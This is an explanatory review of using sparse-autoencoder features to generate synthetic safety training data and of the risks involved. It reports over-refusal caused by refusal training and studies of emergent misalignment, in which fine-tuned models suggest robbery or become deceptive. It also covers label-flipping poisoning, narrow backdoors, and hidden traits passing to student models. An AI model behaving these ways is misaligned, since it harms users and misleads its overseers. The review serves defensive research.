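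A good description of a feature doesn't prove that the model uses the feature as a separate concept, though it may still suggest a useful subject to write about. To test whether carefully learning feature directions helps, a developer could build one target inventory from a normal SAE and another from a soft-frozen one, write the same number of examples for each, and compare the trained models. If the results were equal, that learning would add little to the method. Neither data-writing study includes this test.

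Readable features also aren't necessarily the ones that affect what a model does. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and measured how well language models could describe each SAE's features and how well those features worked for steering. The rank correlation between the two was 0.298, which means that for any two of these SAEs, the one with the more interpretable features is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation disappeared when the researchers looked only at the features with the strongest effects on the model's next word.

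This is weaker evidence against using features to choose subjects for new training data than against using them to steer the model, because fine-tuning on a question about robbery doesn't involve adding the robbery direction to the model's activations. But the argument that a few examples can connect a feature to refusal assumes that the feature plays some part in producing the model's answer, and a readable description of the feature can't establish that.

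### Dictionaries made for safety

One way to keep a dictionary from missing rare concepts is to train it on text in which they're more common. *Safety Dictionary Top-K* trains its SAEs on an equal mixture of BeaverTails and general text. Suppose a concept appears in 1 of every 100,000 tokens of general text and 1 of every 1,000 tokens of safety text. In an equal mixture, it would appear about once in 2,000 tokens, 50 times as often as in general text alone.

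Each of these SAEs also trains on activations from both a base model and its chat version, so the two models share one dictionary. A developer could run the same harmful prompts through both models and see which features change after safety training. That would help test the idea that the base model already has the concept and fine-tuning connects it to refusal.

A weakness of this approach is that the dictionary depends on which subjects the safety dataset covers. If BeaverTails contains no requests for forged cargo papers, adding more of it makes that concept rarer in the SAE's training data. A small amount of safety text may also not be enough. When Smith and colleagues at DeepMind added the prompts used to train their probes to the SAE's fine-tuning data, performance didn't change significantly. They added only a few thousand prompts, far less than the safety text used for the larger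 dictionary, so the two cases may not be comparable.

The data-writing studies trained their SAEs on different kinds of text. The Qwen Team used pretraining text, while Li and colleagues used about 711,000 user queries from chat and instruction datasets, including the collection of attacks. As a compromise, DeepMind's team recommends starting with an SAE trained on pretraining text and fine-tuning it on some chat data.

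A developer can also train several SAEs and choose the one that divides harmful subjects most finely. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *Safe-SAIL*. They took queries about pornography, politics, violence and terror, and had a language model remove the sensitive concept from each one while changing as little else as possible. For each SAE, they counted the features that fired on the original but not on the rewrite in more than a quarter of the pairs. This count was a good indicator of how many safety features an SAE would yield, and it was available before the features had been described. The table shows how many they found in SAEs with different numbers of active features per token.

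| Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The SAE with the best reconstruction had no recognisable safety features. The SAE with 200 active features had the most safety features, though its feature descriptions predicted activations less well than those of the SAE with 20 active features. The input to these SAEs was the output of one component of a layer. Another SAE with 200 active features, which took the layer's full activation vector as input, yielded 505 safety features.

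Li and colleagues also varied the number of active features, but over a much narrower range. Their classifier scored 61.62 with 10 active features, 62.60 with 20 and 62.89 with 40. This test doesn't rule out larger effects above 40. A classifier's average score could also stay the same while the inventory gained or lost some rare subjects.

Weng and colleagues described 1,758 safety features across five layers, but their approach still relies on domains that people chose in advance, and fraud isn't one of them. The requirement that a feature fire on more than a quarter of the pairs also favours common subjects. A dictionary could do very well by this measure and still have no feature for a rare crime.

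### Shared features or useful text

Li and colleagues used Llama's features to write a synthetic data set, which improved the classifiers based on all three of their models. They attribute this to a feature space that the models share. If they are right, a developer could use one good dictionary for many models, including models for which nobody has trained an SAE.

The practical conclusion may be right even if the explanation is wrong. Only text passes from one model to another in this experiment, so a well-written set of toxic queries could help all three classifiers even if they share no features.

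When Li and colleagues tried every combination of feature source, generator and classifier, none of the three models did best with its own features. Llama's features worked best for Mistral and Qwen2, while Mistral's worked best for Llama. This fits the idea that some dictionaries simply give better lists of subjects than others.

It doesn't rule out shared features, because models could represent the same concepts while some SAEs capture them better than others. Gallifant and colleagues found that features from a model with 2 billion parameters could help classify behaviour in a related one with 9 billion. To test for shared features directly, researchers could run the same texts through two models and check whether a feature in one fires on the same ones as a feature in the other. To test the simpler explanation, they could write 200 examples from a human-made list of toxic subjects and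 train all three classifiers on them. If those examples produced similar gains, the transfer result would be weak evidence of shared features.

### One layer at a time

Each of the data-writing studies takes its features from a single layer, and the choice of layer matters. Li and colleagues used layer 16 of Llama and report that layer 24 scored 3.46 points lower on toxicity detection. A loss of that size would remove almost all of their lead over SynAlign in the main comparison. They chose layer 16 partly because it gave better results on this task. A developer without a suitable test would have to guess which layer to use.

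A single layer may also miss abilities that depend on several steps of processing. Li and colleagues tried their method on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | LiveCodeBench before | LiveCodeBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.78 | 84.53 | 12.21 | 12.21 |
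| Mistral 7B | 60.73 | 62.24 | 6.87 | 8.40 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.29 | 85.60 | 10.69 | 11.45 |

The gains are tiny. All six LiveCodeBench percentages fit a test of 131 problems. If that was its size, Llama solved no more problems than before, Mistral solved two more and Qwen2 solved one more. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning relies on circuits spread across many layers, which features from one layer can't describe well. That's plausible, but the test doesn't include another method for comparison, and a small synthetic dataset might do little for maths or programming whatever method guides it.

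The same limit could affect safety data when the harm lies in a combination of requests. Someone might ask for a blank shipping form, then for the usual wording of a customs stamp, then for help making a scan look old. Each message is fairly ordinary and could activate only features for shipping, customs or image editing. Unless the chosen layer combines these into something like forgery, no single feature would mark the conversation as a kind of request missing from the safety data.

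Taking features from several layers would help if a later layer does combine them. The Qwen Team's release covers every layer of its models, so a developer could try this without training anything new. But the same concept may have features in many layers, and counting each as a separate target would enlarge the inventory without adding subjects. The developer would have to group the duplicates first, probably by checking which features fire on the same texts.

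## The risks of producing harmful synthetic data

To fill a gap in safety data, a developer has to write harmful requests on purpose, such as one for a customs declaration that lists a shipment of cigarettes as garden chairs. The danger depends mainly on the answer paired with each request and on who can see the data.

### One request, four risks

| What the developer makes | What could go wrong |
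|---|---|
| The request, paired with a refusal | The model also refuses honest questions about customs forms |
| The request, paired with a completed false declaration | A reader copies the form, or a model trained on it fills in others |
| The request, wrongly labelled harmless | The answer generator writes the false declaration without anyone intending it |
| A published collection of such requests in disguise | Someone tries them on another company's model |

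A smuggler learns nothing new from the request alone, so an example that pairs it with a refusal does little harm if someone reads it. A completed declaration is useful to whoever finds it, even if no model ever trains on it. On some subjects the request is also a risk, because a detailed question about making a weapon, for example, can contain part of the answer.

Wrong labels can also turn an honest question, such as what an inspector checks on a declaration, into a training example of refusal. *Qwen-Scope* derives each label from the risk category that the target feature and the prompt express. If the feature's description is wrong, every example written for it could get the same wrong label. Ten wrong labels on one subject would probably do more damage than ten scattered over many subjects, because the data would contain no correct examples of that subject to offset them.

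A dataset of disguised harmful requests can cause harm even if every response in it is a proper refusal, because attackers can use the prompts on other models. Jiang and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse only direct requests still complied with most disguised ones, and their public dataset, WildJailbreak, contains tens of thousands of disguised harmful prompts. Publishing the prompts also lets other developers train their models to refuse them, which makes those prompts less useful to attackers over time.

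### A list of weak points

The list of missing features identifies subjects on which a model may not have learned to refuse harmful requests. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests overall and 30% of those on missing subjects. Someone with the list would need about three requests to get an answer, compared with about 100 for someone guessing at random. The list would save much less effort against the Qwen Team's feature-driven model, because that model complied with 24% of the harmful test prompts.

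Many entries in a list of features missing from the safety training data would not help an attacker, because refusal often generalises to subjects outside that data. Testing the model on each missing feature produces a more dangerous list of subjects on which the model is known to comply. A developer should probably guard this second list more carefully than the first, at least until retraining has closed the gaps.

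Withholding a list of the features missing from a safety dataset offers little protection when the dataset, model and SAE are all public. For example, anyone can run WildJailbreak through Qwen3-8B and its released SAE and see which features never fire. A company that trains on private safety data is harder to examine this way.

The same procedure could train the opposite behaviour. If someone reversed the labels, the generator would write helpful answers to harmful requests and refusals to harmless ones. Verification wouldn't catch this, since it checks only whether the prompt activates the feature. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, swapping about 500 labels cut a reward model's safety score by 9 points, which suggests that a targeted attack needs little data.

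An attacker who wants a model that never refuses has easier options than using features to build training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier studies that weakened models' refusals by fine-tuning on small amounts of harmful data, or even harmless data. Features would be more useful for making a narrow change that ordinary tests might miss, such as training a model to behave normally except when someone asks for false customs papers.

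Both data-writing studies acknowledge the possibility of misuse. Li and colleagues say in their impact statement that targeting specific features could help someone generate or amplify harmful content. As precautions, they concentrate on goals that improve safety, filter and review the data, and recommend human oversight where safety is critical. They also plan to prioritize code and aggregate metadata in any release, limit potentially harmful examples and provide guidance on safe use. They don't say there what the filters remove or who reviews the data. Withholding examples also gives limited protection because their code is public and can be used to produce new ones.

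*Qwen-Scope* acknowledges that interpretability research "does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse". Its terms forbid using the tools to interfere with models' capabilities for purposes other than scientific research, or to create and spread harmful information, including violent, pornographic and discriminatory content. Violators automatically lose permission to use the tools and bear legal liability. These penalties might deter a company, but an anonymous user who loses permission still has the files. The terms also leave it unclear whether a company may write harmful requests to train its own commercial product to refuse them.

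### When bad answers spread

Training a model on harmful answers about one subject may lead it to give harmful answers about others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer at a time and asked the resulting models 44 questions from outside the training data. A grading model checked the responses for malicious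 intent and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts.

Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every subject, while training on correct answers didn't. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, one model was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, so a quick read of a dataset may miss the more harmful errors. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the version with it, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing earlier safety training.

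Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Wang and colleagues also cite work that found 40% misalignment in models with as few as 14 billion parameters.

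Differences in measurement may explain some of this disagreement. Domingues and colleagues point out that most studies use from a few to about 50 test questions, and that the results change with the questions, the judge and the scoring threshold. Their own test has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They compare each model with itself before fine-tuning and leave out questions on the subject of the training data. Across eight open models and 13 training sets, models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ widely in which behaviours had changed.

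A repair can also look better on one measure than on another. In the Llama experiment, steering the misaligned model towards honesty raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, above its 56.3% before the bad training. Yet at least a fifth of its answers on the misalignment test were still misaligned.

### Persona features as an early warning

Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features to look for the cause. They measured each feature's average activation on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, selected the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, and steered GPT-4o with each of them. Ten of these features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made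 the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The researchers think pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. If the training answers are bad, making a suitably bad character more active lowers the loss. The model then takes on that character's other habits along with the bad advice.

The toxic persona feature can give a warning before misaligned behaviour appears. The researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were incorrect for health advice, and 75% for code. But the feature was noticeably more active at 5% incorrect answers, when the misalignment score was still 0%. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

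A developer could measure the feature's activation on a fixed set of prompts before and after fine-tuning a model on synthetic safety data. A second model trained on data known to be good would show how much the activation changes during ordinary fine-tuning. *Qwen-Scope* suggests such comparisons as a future use of its SAEs, although developers would first have to find the relevant features in Qwen's dictionaries. A rise in activation would be a reason to inspect the data, but it wouldn't prove that the data contained bad answers.

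Wang and colleagues caution that their case was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grading model could detect it easily, and the fine-tuning was short. Without using the misalignment questions, they found that the main persona features were among the 100 whose activations rose most on the fine-tuning data, but someone would still have to recognise those features as important.

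The general problem was easy to reverse once it was found. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 secure examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Similarly, a model that had learned to fill in false customs forms might seem normal after general retraining but still falsify the forms.

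### When the answers are refusals

The best evidence that refusal data doesn't cause emergent misalignment comes from comparisons that keep the prompts the same but change the answers. Domingues and colleagues made this comparison for 12 of their 13 training sets, and the models trained on good answers showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. Wang and colleagues' results with correct answers also support this conclusion.

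Neither comparison tests refusal training directly. Wang and colleagues' prompts were ordinary requests for advice or code, and the good answers were helpful ones. Training a model to refuse harmful requests seems unlikely to strengthen a toxic persona, but a developer could check by running the tests for emergent misalignment after safety training. It is well documented that refusal training can also make models refuse harmless prompts. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a small Qwen model's probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% partway through refusal training.

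A few wrong labels probably wouldn't cause broad misalignment either. The Qwen Team's feature-driven mixture had 50,000 general instructions and 8,000 safety examples, about half of them harmful. If 2% of the 4,000 harmful requests had received helpful answers, the mixture would contain 80 bad answers, or about 0.14% of the data. Even with health advice, Wang and colleagues needed 25% bad data to cause misalignment, which would be 14,500 examples here. They warn that 25% isn't a safe limit, because researchers have changed models' behaviour with far less in earlier data-poisoning studies. The 80 answers could also teach the model to comply with harmful requests on the same subjects without making it broadly misaligned.

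Some developers use harmful answers as negative examples, as the Qwen Team did with repetition in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused emergent misalignment when it rewarded incorrect answers. Penalising a harmful answer trains the model away from it, so the training risk should be lower, provided the reward model scores the answer correctly. The developer still has to store the harmful text safely or delete it.

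### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a perfectly labelled dataset might carry traits of the model that wrote it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model trains on the remaining sequences without seeing the instruction, and sometimes answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

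Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 examples per dataset and found that the effect depends heavily on the setup. Important settings include the rank of the LoRA adapter, which determines how much the added matrices can change the model, and the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

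| System prompt in training | System prompt in test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen's default | None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT's | ChatGPT's | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| None | None | 13.1% | 19.9% | 16.0% | 11.4% |

Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and mostly disappeared when the system prompt changed. It also disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. They conclude that it is a fragile side effect of LoRA and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour.

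That is less reassuring for a deployed model than it sounds. A developer who fine-tunes with LoRA may well use the same system prompt in training and in the finished product, and the trait transferred under those conditions. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also found transfer in eight new kinds of training task, though it was uneven. With summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did.

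Traits more worrying than a favourite animal can also spread this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) and a tendency to hack while carrying out tasks both transferred. It also reports that the effect was sensitive to the exact setup.

Generating the data with a different model from the one being trained seems to help. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers would transfer between the OLMo and Qwen model families, in both directions. None of the six attempts showed clear transfer. The largest rise was from 11.9% to 13.2%, and four of the six rates fell.

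This evidence suggests that the Qwen Team's main experiment had a fairly low risk of passing on hidden traits, because GPT models wrote the data for a Qwen model. Li and colleagues' Llama-based toxicity classifier did better with data written by the same Llama model than with data from GPT-4o mini, but training a model on data it generated is riskier. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning with Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) measured it in a Llama model. A developer may therefore have to choose between a generator that suits the model being trained and one that is unlikely to pass on hidden traits.

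A generator can only pass on a trait it has, and in these experiments researchers usually gave it the trait deliberately. But an ordinary chat model may refuse to write harmful requests for safety data, or may tone them down, so a developer might use a model without safety training instead. Wang and colleagues' version of GPT-4o without safety training had a misalignment score of 7% before any bad fine-tuning, partly because it suggested suicide to vulnerable users.

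It would be safer to let such a model write only the prompts and have a safety-trained model write the answers. Supervised fine-tuning computes its loss on the answers, so the trained model doesn't learn to imitate the prompts. Nief and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's answers, so their experiments don't show whether a trait could also pass through prompts alone.

Reading the dataset won't reveal a hidden trait. Training gradients could serve as a check, since Hadley and Gultepe found that when they produced the data by steering the teacher, the gradients correlated with the steering direction. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents a method that detected and prevented the trait's transfer without harming performance on the training task. Both results are recent and come from experiments in which the researchers had planted the trait themselves.

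### Safeguards while writing the data

The simplest safeguard is to pair harmful requests only with refusals. The data then contains no harmful answers for anyone to copy, and none of the bad answers that cause emergent misalignment. But training on refusals alone leads to the over-refusal that *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* describes, so the data also needs harmless requests on the same subjects.

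Those harmless counterparts bring back some of the risk. An explanation of what customs officers inspect helps an honest exporter, but it also slightly helps a smuggler. In chemistry or computer security, the difference between a good answer and a harmful one can be much smaller. Helpful answers to sensitive questions therefore need more careful review than refusals do.

Checking the labels with a second model would catch some mistakes before they produce harmful answers. Suppose a synthetic set has 2,000 harmful requests and the first model labels 2% of them harmless, which could lead to 40 harmful answers. An independent checker that catches 90% of these errors leaves four, but a checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the first model might catch only half and leave 20. If the model generating the answers refuses a mislabeled request, that also prevents a harmful answer, but the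 dataset then contains a refusal to a prompt labeled harmless.

If the developer checks labels before generating answers, a mislabelled request never gets a harmful answer. If people can't read every example, they should start with those labelled harmless, because only those can get a harmful answer. They should also read several examples for the same feature together, to spot a wrong feature description that has mislabelled them all.

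### Deciding what to release

Developers differ in how much potentially harmful material they publish. Jiang and colleagues released all four types of prompt in WildJailbreak, with their responses. The Qwen Team released its SAEs under terms that forbid misuse. Li and colleagues prioritised releasing code and aggregate figures over harmful examples, though their paper includes a few milder queries, including one about stealing from a neighbour. Wang and colleagues' appendix includes the prompt templates they used to generate wrong answers. These templates help other researchers repeat the experiment, but they would also help someone who wanted to create a misaligned model.

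Gated access is a compromise between publishing a dataset and keeping it private. People have to identify themselves and accept conditions before downloading it. The developer can turn some of them away and has a record of those it accepts, but can't recall a copy once somebody passes it on. Gating makes the most sense for disguised harmful prompts, since they are the part of the dataset that someone could use directly against other models. Publishing the harmless disguised prompts would still reveal what the disguises look like.

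A developer can also publish statistics about features instead of text. Li and colleagues' figure of 214 missing toxicity features, for example, gives an attacker almost nothing to use. Publishing the features' index numbers is riskier when the dictionary is public, because anyone can look up what those features respond to and write new examples. Publishing only statistics also makes it harder for other researchers to find errors, since they could check a coverage percentage but not whether the requests had the right labels or the answers were good refusals.

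For some subjects, it may be best not to generate anything. A precise question about a biological weapon can point its reader towards a working method, and in some countries sexual text about children is illegal even when it's fictional. Filtering the output isn't enough, because the material exists as soon as the generator writes it. The developer would have to remove the features for these subjects from the inventory before generation starts and leave the work to specialists with the necessary legal authority. A filter on users' requests could also cover these subjects without new training examples.

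Leaving features out also changes how a developer should report coverage. If an inventory has 400 features and the developer excludes 12 as too dangerous, a dataset that covers the other 388 covers 97% of the full inventory but 100% of the permitted features. Reporting both figures lets readers see that gaps remain without revealing the excluded subjects.
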